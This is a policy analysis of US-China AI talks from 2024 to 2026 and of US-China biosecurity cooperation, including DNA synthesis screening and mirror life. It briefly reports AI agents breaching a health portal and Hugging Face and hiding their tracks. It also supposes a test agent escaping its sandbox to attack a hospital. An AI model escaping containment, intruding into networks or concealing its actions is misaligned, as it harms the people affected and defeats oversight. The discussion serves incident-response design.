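Between May 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed on one principle about nuclear weapons, twice opened a dialogue on AI, and promised to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two presidents also agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither government has put that in writing.

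### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two delegations came to Geneva in May 2024 with different aims. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department's envoy for critical technology led the American side. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, rather than its arms-control department. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that four other Chinese agencies provided support. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing seemed to treat AI much as it had treated climate change, as a technical subject that could also help stabilise the wider relationship.

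Knight and Singer blame the failure in Geneva partly on this mismatch, and describe the Americans as technical experts. Asia Society thinks neither side sent people with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a White House technology policy official knows more about AI than a regional diplomat but does not test models professionally. The channel did not continue after the change of American president in January 2025.

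In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

The Lima statement leaves open how much an AI system may do before a person decides. Suppose the system misreads radar data as an incoming attack and recommends a launch. A president with ten minutes to respond would still control the decision but would have little chance of catching the mistake.

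### Three summits in 2026

President Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that they had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no matching statement, Asia Society notes. But Bessent called upcoming talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, aisafetychina reports.

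The September agreement is the best documented, because both governments put it in writing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announces a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement to set up the incident channel. China's foreign ministry described both results in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese ministry kept "AI".

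Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious at the White House, saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

China's commerce ministry added that the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue that month, during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent leads those trade talks for Washington. The two governments have therefore discussed AI alongside tariffs, although Knight and Singer wanted the two subjects kept separate.

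According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue in Shenzhen to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Washington had not published its own account by the next day.

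The promised November round took place if the presidents' own meeting counts as one, which is how the Korea Times read the fact sheet. But that meeting lasted an hour and also had to cover trade and Taiwan, which left little time to compare ways of testing models. News coverage of the summit does not mention a separate working session on AI, so there probably was none in Shenzhen, although officials could have met without announcing it. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

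### What Bessent says the presidents agreed

Bessent gave his account of the military understanding in a CNBC interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from that interview. The first is that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, the attack would violate the first version but not the second.

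No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xi may have said something specific in private, or he may have repeated China's usual phrase about human control and Bessent interpreted it as a military commitment.

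Either version would go further than the Lima statement by covering conventional weapons. But the Lima statement requires human control, and Bessent speaks only of involvement. This is a weaker standard, because a commander who approves each machine recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

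### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel depends first on each government hearing about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A June 2026 executive order invites American developers to give agencies advanced models up to 30 days before release, so that the agencies can assess the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the process is voluntary and doesn't cover incidents that have already happened. China could reasonably base a reporting duty on the severity levels in TC260's emergency guide.

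The two governments then have to agree which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian health portal would have met Triolo's threshold if the portal had been Chinese, but it might not have met Chan's.

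A low threshold would produce more false alarms and reveal more about each country's companies. It would also give the staff practice and let each side learn what an honest warning from the other looks like. These benefits are a good reason to start with a low threshold, at least for incidents that reveal little about the model.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to report an attack it ordered, so for attacks the channel would be useful mainly when criminals or terrorists were responsible.

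Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff to read the messages, perhaps within existing safety institutes. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Why neither government has an obvious office for it

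Asia Society finds no single body in either capital that can test models, assess the threat to national security, judge the effects on industry, coordinate with diplomats and get a political decision.

Within the US government, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but it cannot order companies to do anything. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being.

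The National Security Agency has expertise and much more influence, but it conducts cyber operations against other countries, which makes it an awkward partner for talks with China. The National Cyber Director has tried to take the lead on frontier models, though his office mostly coordinates network defence. Treasury Secretary Bessent has the president's trust, but his department has little background in AI and he has a small staff.

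The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society says that no other part of the US government has regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models.

China's commerce ministry is no better placed than its foreign ministry to direct the military, the security services or the economic planners. The Chinese bodies that evaluate models, including some members of CnAISDA, also appear to lack the access to leading developers that CAISI has built in the United States.

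Asia Society concludes that a leader's approval without such offices "produces a channel, not a process". Over one to two years, it expects only technical exchanges under political supervision and a few narrow measures on cyberattacks and biological misuse. The talks would cover loss of control only in the most optimistic case.

### How a runaway agent could test the channel

Suppose an American company is testing whether an AI agent can find software flaws. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital's systems slow down, and its technicians trace the intrusion to servers in the United States.

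The company may not know yet, because an agent can try to cover its tracks, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did. Once an engineer notices, the company has to decide whether to tell the government. If the law does not require disclosure, its lawyers may prefer to wait until the facts are clearer.

If the company does call Washington, officials have to work out who may warn China. The NSA might first want to confirm that the intrusion is not an American operation. The Commerce Department might object to saying anything about the model. Each step is reasonable, but together they could take days.

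Meanwhile the hospital has reported the intrusion, and China's security services are looking for an American attack. If the warning goes to the foreign ministry, a diplomat has to find someone who can judge whether it is true. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, researcher Christopher LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

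An assurance alone would not be enough, because an attacker would give the same one. The warning would be more convincing if Chinese technicians could check it against their own records. It could list the internet addresses the agent used, the time it entered, and the time the company would shut it down. If the intrusion stopped at that minute, the Chinese side would know that the warning came from people who controlled the agent, but still could not be sure that the break-in was an accident.

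None of this would require the Americans to explain how the model works. This matters because Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Sisson says that if the agent had reached nuclear command systems instead of a hospital, word should go quickly to both countries' leaders.

The channel would help less with an open-weight model. If someone in a third country altered a Chinese model and set it to attack an American hospital, the developer might not know the copy existed. Beijing could not shut it down and could only deny responsibility.

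### When Beijing does not answer

China has refused to talk in tense moments before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. That November both governments promised to resume talks on defence policy, as the Carnegie Endowment recorded. But in July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

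Both cases suggest that Beijing treats contact partly as something it can withhold to show displeasure. The 2020 scare over the South China Sea, when the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts to reassure them, apparently went better. One difference is that in 2020 the Chinese were alarmed and wanted reassurance, while in 2023 they would have had to answer for something embarrassing.

Beijing may therefore be more likely to answer an AI incident channel when China is the victim. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want to know why. A Chinese agent breaking into an American hospital would be closer to the balloon incident. Written alerts would help a little, because a government can receive one without agreeing to a conversation. Regular test messages would also make it harder to blame silence on a technical fault.

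Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons even though arms-control talks had been suspended four months earlier. But a principle is easier to agree on than the details, and the specialists who could have worked out what the Lima statement requires no longer had an official forum.

The 2026 summits do not seem to have restored it. The White House's list of results from September, as reported by The Korea Times, covers Iran's nuclear programme but not talks on the American and Chinese arsenals. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In arms control, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first, but Xi used the phrase for the relationship as a whole and went on to discuss subjects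 including trade and drug control.

### Trading chips for safety promises

Some people would use the chip controls as a bargaining tool. China wants advanced American chips, and the United States wants Chinese developers to test dangerous models and hold some of them back. A trade could give Beijing a reason to accept limits it would otherwise refuse, and it would also address the complaint Chinese diplomats raised in Geneva.

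One objection to the bargain is that Beijing could break its promises after receiving chips that Washington cannot take back, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has. The chips would also help Chinese companies build the powerful models that the promises are meant to restrict. And if Washington rewards safety measures, Beijing has a reason to delay the ones it would have taken anyway.

It is also unclear whether the two sides could agree on terms. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they may buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. Beijing would presumably want better chips than the H200. Trump suggested he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

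Renting out computing power would be a safer concession than selling chips, because the owner can cut off access if the customer breaks the agreement. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to close that option by tightening its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

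China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of their meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This is some evidence against McGuire's view of what Beijing wants from talks, because Beijing did not make the talks conditional on the rule being withdrawn.

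The evidence is limited because Beijing had other reasons to be friendly. It wanted to prevent further controls, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. Beijing could also slow the dialogue quietly by sending junior officials or postponing the next session.

Chan thinks a grand bargain is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also says Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. McGuire expects a lead to get China to negotiate, but on Chan's account it has so far mostly made Washington more comfortable with talks.

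### The official agenda and the common ground

Officials did not choose the subjects on which the two countries' own documents agree most. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected a month before the Geneva talks. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. The team sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two of the researchers rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

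They found strong overlap on two risks: that AI systems are unreliable, and that users learn too little about how they work. Among ways to govern AI, the strong matches were using AI itself to improve safety and consulting companies, academics and other interested groups. The items on the official agenda did less well:

| On the official agenda | Closest finding in the documents |
|---|---|
| Methods for testing models before release | Moderate overlap. Both countries want tests, but they look for different things |
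| Alerts about serious incidents | Weak overlap on information disclosure, the nearest topic |
| Keeping AI under human control | Some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades oversight, but much more discussion in the United States |
| People in military decisions | Not among the topics compared |

Officials may have chosen well despite the weak overlap. Two governments can warn each other about accidents without having similar disclosure rules, and they would gain little from a summit on whether AI should be reliable. The comparison is more useful for identifying where the two sides will need to explain more to each other, but it is dated. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, many from a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. In China, TC260 has since written at length about loss of control and weapons.

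The comparison is most helpful on testing. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the question under Biden's order was how much an AI system would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A test by CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to name a poison and still give a skilled chemist useful advice.

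Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, since neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. It expects cyberattacks to be harder to discuss, because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure and copying American AI models.

Access to models could become a problem even for the easier subject. Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system itself. Officials in Washington tend to hear this as a request for American technology. The Americans have less need to ask, because they can download many of China's leading models and test them without permission.

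## What cooperation on biosecurity has achieved

American and Chinese health officials have worked together on disease for more than twenty years, sometimes in the same offices. Their record is longer than that of cooperation on AI and includes a pandemic, so it is better evidence of whether joint work changes what institutions do and whether it survives a crisis. The work helped China get better at finding new diseases, but it did not get Beijing to share what outside investigators needed to trace the origin of Covid-19.

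### Public health work after SARS

When SARS broke out in southern China in 2002, the authorities hid the outbreak and turned down help from foreign experts. The disease spread to 29 countries. China then rebuilt its disease-control system on the American model. According to Bouey's (2020) testimony to a commission of the US Congress, staff from an earlier centre in Shanghai had studied systems in the United States, Europe, Russia, Japan and Singapore. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stood out for its reputation, epidemiology and laboratory science. As with CnAISDA, Chinese experts chose the foreign model themselves.

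The two countries also ran joint programmes. One on HIV began in 2002 and built up laboratories and treatment guidelines before it deteriorated, according to the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *A Look Back at U.S.-China Cooperation on HIV*. From 2004 the two disease-control agencies worked together on influenza. Before then, China monitored flu through eight laboratories and 31 hospitals, which missed many of the viruses in circulation. The Americans also helped train Chinese field epidemiologists, who trace how an outbreak spreads.

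In 2013 people in eastern China fell ill with H7N9, a bird flu virus not previously seen in humans. China reported the cases to the World Health Organization (WHO), and Chinese scientists posted the virus's genetic sequences in an international database, so laboratories abroad could start work on tests and vaccines before they had a sample. Staff from the WHO's Beijing office and China's CDC reviewed the episode in *Information sharing during A(H7N9) outbreak in China* (Vong et al., 2013). They concluded that the public health and veterinary services would have coordinated better if they had planned together beforehand.

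The American CDC counts its support for the H7N9 response among its main accomplishments in China. Cooperation very probably made Chinese laboratories faster and more accurate, but it probably had less effect on China's decision to disclose the outbreak. Hiding SARS had already embarrassed China's leaders, and since 2007 the International Health Regulations had required governments to share information about such outbreaks.

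### Fewer Americans in Beijing

The United States had withdrawn much of its health staff from China before Covid-19 appeared. The American CDC's headcount there fell from about 47 in January 2017 to about 14, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, checked Joe Biden's claim that only four people were left and found that the total was higher, but that no American staff remained in the posts most relevant to the new coronavirus.

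One of the lost posts was held by an epidemiologist working inside China's disease-control agency. Reuters reported in *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak* that she left in July 2019 and the administration eliminated her job. Had she stayed, she might have heard about the strange pneumonia in Wuhan some days before the US government did. But she would have depended on what her Chinese colleagues knew and dared to tell her, and she could not have made the Chinese government publish anything.

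Personal ties helped at least once. In January 2020 Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, posted the first public genome of SARS-CoV-2 on behalf of his Chinese collaborator Zhang Yongzhen. Other scientists used it to design tests and vaccines.

### What is known about the origin of Covid-19

In early 2021 the WHO sent experts to Wuhan for a month-long investigation. They concluded that a laboratory origin was "extremely unlikely" and that frozen imports might have brought the virus to China (Fortune, 2021). The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the assessment was not extensive enough and asked for more complete data. The United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries criticised the findings.

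A second WHO panel, with 27 members, reported in June 2025. WHO (2025) said that the panel still lacked much of the information it needed and that every hypothesis about the origin of COVID-19 had to remain under consideration. According to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025), the WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories.

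This establishes that China withheld relevant data. The origin of the virus is still contested, but 23 of the panel's members wrote in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The panel could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Global News reported that one member resigned and three others had their names taken off the report.

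The published evidence may favour an animal origin for COVID-19 partly because scientists have seen data from market samples but not laboratory records. Chinese scientists collected samples at a Wuhan market in 2020, but sequences from them appeared in an international database only in early 2023, and only briefly, according to SBS's *WHO urges China to release all data after new clue found*. Foreign researchers who saw the data while it was available found signs that raccoon dogs had been at the market and might have been infected. China therefore also held back evidence that supported an animal origin, so its secrecy is not good evidence for a laboratory origin.

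Between 2014 and 2019, the US National Institutes of Health paid about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, for research on bat coronaviruses. In one experiment, researchers gave a known bat virus the spike protein of another, and mice infected with the hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original. Scientists and politicians still argue about whether this was "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

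The hybrid viruses in the grant reports differ too much from the virus that causes Covid-19 to have been its source, but this does not rule out that the institute held a closer relative it never reported. Although the grant had paid for research, the American funders did not get the institute's laboratory notebooks when they later asked for them. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

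### Two lessons from the same failure

Supporters of cooperation conclude that the United States left too early. Seligsohn's *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the US-China Health Relationship* recommends that Washington fully staff its health offices in China again and resume agreements with Chinese scientific bodies, especially on joint use of data. It also calls for an international system for monitoring coronaviruses, like the one that exists for influenza. Laboratories in many countries would then exchange data routinely, so a government would not be deciding whether to share it for the first time in the middle of an emergency.

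Critics conclude that years of help achieved little when China had something to hide, and that American money should not support dangerous experiments in laboratories Americans cannot inspect. They now have the stronger position in Washington. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern.

Each side is right about a different kind of work. The notebooks are a good reason not to pay for risky experiments abroad, but not to stop training epidemiologists or exchanging flu data. Seligsohn's proposal for routine surveillance would probably help in the first weeks of an outbreak, when doctors need a genome and a case count, but it would help less with an inquiry into who was responsible. Beijing has resisted questions about responsibility, much as it declined the American call after the balloon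 incident.

### How the Tianjin Guidelines came about

While the two governments were arguing about Wuhan, scientists from both countries together wrote the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, ten principles meant to keep biological research from contributing to weapons. Tianjin University traces the idea to 2015, when the Chinese government proposed a model code for biologists under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. In 2016 the university's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy drafted a working paper on the code, which China and Pakistan submitted to a conference of the treaty's members.

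The Americans joined much later, in January 2021, when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, began working with Tianjin to turn the Chinese and Pakistani text into general principles. The partnership says its coordinator, Peter McGrath, drafted and edited parts of the new text. The organisers also held two online workshops that spring and took comments from scientists in more than 20 countries, according to the Johns Hopkins center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*.

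The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) acknowledged support from both the US State Department and China's foreign ministry. The academies' steering committee endorsed the guidelines on 7 July 2021. The signatories of the InterAcademy Partnership's *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) include Depei Liu, a Chinese medical scientist, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. China's ambassador then sent the guidelines to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021). A senior Chinese diplomat also presented them at a meeting in Geneva, according to the South China Morning Post.

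Scientists therefore stayed in contact through the crisis, as officials on both sides wanted. But neither government had to reveal anything under the guidelines, and China gained international approval for an idea it had been promoting for six years. The guidelines are thus weak evidence that outsiders can change Chinese policy, but better evidence that Americans can help improve and spread a Chinese proposal, which may be easier than getting Beijing to accept a foreign one.

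The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, endorsed the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists*, but the guidelines are voluntary. They encourage scientists, institutions and governments to build parts of the text into their own rules. The network also called on members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the guidelines, though their endorsement would not have obliged any laboratory to change what it does.

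### Whether practice changed

Some of the best evidence on practice comes from a survey of Chinese companies that make DNA to order. Weiwen Zhang, a synthetic biologist at the Tianjin centre, presented it in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025). Such companies can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and by checking who the customer is. Without screening, someone who could not steal a virus might order its genes and assemble them.

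Zhang found that screening varied between companies four years after the guidelines. Some companies checked sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, while others checked only those of 200 or more, which lets a buyer order a dangerous gene in shorter pieces. Some updated their databases of dangerous sequences monthly and others once a year. Screening did not happen in real time, although making the DNA typically takes a day. The companies relied too heavily on the customer's identity. They also worried about the cost of compulsory screening because their profit margins were very low.

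The survey has no figures from before 2021, so it cannot show whether practice had improved. The guidelines were also written more for scientists than for companies. But one of Zhang's findings helps explain what does change conduct. The companies applied low standards to domestic orders and high standards to international ones, so they evidently knew how to screen domestic orders more carefully.

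American purchasing rules are a likely reason. A 2024 US framework encouraged DNA suppliers to declare that they screen their orders, so that federally funded laboratories could buy from them. In *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) expect more companies, including multinationals that operate in China, to make such declarations to win these customers. According to ChinaTalk, a branch of the genomics company BGI had already joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary screening group, in 2017, four years before the guidelines. GenScript is also a member. Access to foreign customers therefore probably did more than the ten principles to encourage screening, much as American rewards did more than persuasion to limit China's missile exports.

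Neither China nor the US had a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders when Wang and colleagues wrote. In February 2026 two US senators, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill that would create one in the US, according to NTI (2026). Trump's 2025 order had required the existing American framework to be revised, and *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR in the US health department, says an update will follow once a new version is ready. China can fairly say that the US does not yet require its own companies to do what it might ask of Chinese ones.

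Wang and colleagues want China to build its own screening system. They object that platforms based on American guidance check customers against US export-control lists, so a Chinese company using one could end up enforcing American trade restrictions on Chinese laboratories. They also worry about sending order data abroad, and suggest screening locally first. Their objection is reasonable, and a separate Chinese system could work just as well if it caught the same sequences. But if the two systems didn't share warnings, a buyer could split a dangerous order between an American company and a Chinese one, and neither company would see the full order.

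An agreement between the two countries would still leave gaps. By Zhang's figures, China had about 13% of the world market for DNA synthesis in 2023. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers in poorer countries have no instructions to screen. AI tools may also soon design harmful sequences that match nothing on existing lists.

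### Rules for dangerous research

China's Biosecurity Law, adopted in 2020, brought together separate rules on epidemics, laboratories, biotechnology and bioterrorism. Work on it began before Covid-19, but the pandemic sped it up, according to the Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026). The law puts the Party's National Security Commission in charge of strategy and leaves daily work to the ministries. Other rules sort pathogens into four groups by danger and set the laboratory safety level for each.

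Rules are weaker for dual-use research, whose results could help people do harm as well as prevent it. The centre's report says that ministries' responsibilities for such research can overlap and that China needs to update its risk categories as gene editing and DNA synthesis improve. The report lists regulations on biotechnology research among China's safeguards, but it cites a draft that the science ministry published for comment in 2019.

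The report also finds that Chinese institutions worry most about natural epidemics and misinformation. It rates their concern about deliberate misuse as "low to moderate", with a limited institutional response. This rating is unlikely to be an attempt to make China look bad, because the report's author, Jiuling Li, is based in China, avoids judging political decisions, and writes that the gaps "do not indicate shortcomings". Outsiders who want to discuss engineered pandemics may first have to convince Chinese officials that the subject deserves more attention, as Siegfried Hecker had to do with nuclear terrorism.

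The United States increasingly regulates Chinese biotechnology as several kinds of threat at once. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) attributes new restrictions to concerns about dependence on Chinese suppliers, commercial competition and biosecurity. When the same measures serve all these purposes, Chinese scientists have reason to suspect that an American safety proposal is also meant to hold back their industry.

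### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to look for ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban and would use AI for verification.

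The Asia Centre for Health Security credits China with submitting the treaty's voluntary declarations, joining its working groups and supporting verification. Its source is a Chinese position paper from 2011, which shows what China said then but not what inspections it would accept now.

The treaty may already require its members to do more than they are doing. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that it covers synthetic DNA and obliges members to control it, so they should adopt screening. If this is right, China or the United States would be fulfilling a duty it accepted decades ago by passing a screening law, not making a concession to the other. But the treaty has no body that could impose this interpretation on a government that disagreed.

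Unofficial talks have produced a narrower agenda. A joint statement by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association makes preventing misuse by non-state actors a shared priority and calls for joint assessments of new biological risks, including those from AI. Accidents and secret state programmes would be harder to discuss than terrorism, because each would raise questions about a government's own laboratories.

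### Chinese scientists and mirror life

Chinese scientists helped start the debate about mirror life. Natural proteins and DNA each come in one of two possible mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms, but nobody has made one. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants whose defences could not detect it.

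At the end of 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) in *Science*, warning against creating mirror organisms. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes this as a warning of an existential risk to humanity. The signatories included Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin and Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre that had worked on the guidelines with Zhang's colleagues. Working together on the guidelines may have made it easier to bring Chinese scientists in, though Zhang's expertise is enough to explain why the organisers would want him.

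Another signatory, Chenli Liu of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, leads a ten-year plan to build ordinary cells from non-living molecules. More than 100 scientists from six Asian countries helped draw it up, according to the institutes' *Asian Scientists Unveil 10-year Roadmap to Build Synthetic Cells* (2026). The cells are meant to reproduce themselves, according to CGTN's *China-led team unveils Asia's first synthetic cell roadmap* (2026). If the method works, someone could try it with mirror-image parts. Liu has publicly opposed that step, which is useful because he leads the plan, but his signature does not bind the other laboratories.

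Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, the best-known Chinese scientist in mirror biology, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that people exaggerate the risks, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. He thinks mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", as quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. His laboratory has already copied mirror DNA and made mirror RNA from it. According to Westlake University's page *Ting Zhu*, the laboratory is now working on a system to make mirror proteins, which would complete the basic machinery for making proteins from genes.

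Zhu knows the technical obstacles well, but strict limits could stop his own research. He can also point to benefits, since the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and some might make long-lasting drugs. Most of the disagreement is about where research should stop. Zhu could continue under a ban on building a mirror cell, but might not be able to under a ban on making its essential parts. Futurism reports that some scientists have given up mirror-life research altogether, so the warning has had some effect, but Zhu's laboratory has not stopped.

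Both sides of the argument include Chinese and Western scientists. Zhang and Liu signed the warning with Americans, and Zhu has supporters in the West, including a German biochemist who told reporters that it was too early to restrict research. Chinese officials who want to limit mirror life can therefore cite Chinese scientists and don't have to present the idea as foreign.

### Where biology differs from AI

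Biology gives outsiders more to work with than AI does in some respects and much less in others:

| | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | The WHO, the weapons treaty and a flu network already exist | The two governments opened their current dialogue in 2026 |
| What to test for | DNA companies can compare an order with known pathogens, though new designs may escape | Experts still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them |
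| What outsiders can examine | They need samples, records or access to a laboratory | They can download many leading Chinese models and test them |
| What restraint costs | Little for screening or mirror cells; more for drug research | Potentially a lead in a technology both governments consider decisive |

Agreement depends most on how much the parties would have to give up. No company is close to selling a mirror bacterium, so scientists can abandon the idea before governments and investors depend on it the way they already depend on AI. The mirror-life debate is therefore a hopeful example for other early-stage technologies, but it is weak evidence about whether China would slow its leading AI companies.

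Access is easier in AI than in biosecurity, since outsiders cannot download what a laboratory in Wuhan stored in its freezers in 2019. Beijing also treats genetic resources as a sovereign asset and a matter of national security, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*. China's rules on these resources go back to 1998, so better relations with Washington would probably not be enough to make the data available.

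AI may lose this advantage if Chinese developers stop publishing their models, and it never applied to accidents inside a company. An investigator who wanted to know why a Chinese agent had attacked a hospital would need the developer's logs, just as the WHO needed Wuhan's laboratory records. The Covid-19 dispute suggests arranging access to such records in advance. The two governments could agree which logs a developer must keep and which of those it would share after an incident.

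## What contact costs: leaked knowledge, legal danger and backlash

Sharing the logs needed to explain why an AI agent attacked a hospital could also show a rival how the developer built the agent. Most useful contact has some drawback of this kind. Critics of engagement worry that it gives away knowledge, exposes participants to investigation or arrest, and provokes a political reaction that makes later work harder. Researchers have measured some of the harm to scientists, but the evidence on leaks is mostly reasoning about what could happen.

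### How a conversation about safety can leak

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts subjects for unofficial dialogue by two dangers. One is proliferation, in which a rival learns how to build AI systems that are more useful for attacks or military work. The other is unintended disclosure, in which a rival learns how capable the other side's systems are when that side's government wanted to keep this secret.

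Safety research can cause proliferation by making models more useful, as training on human feedback does. It can also help developers unintentionally. Guest and Williams note that interpretability research, which studies how models reach their answers, seems to have helped developers build models that can process longer texts.

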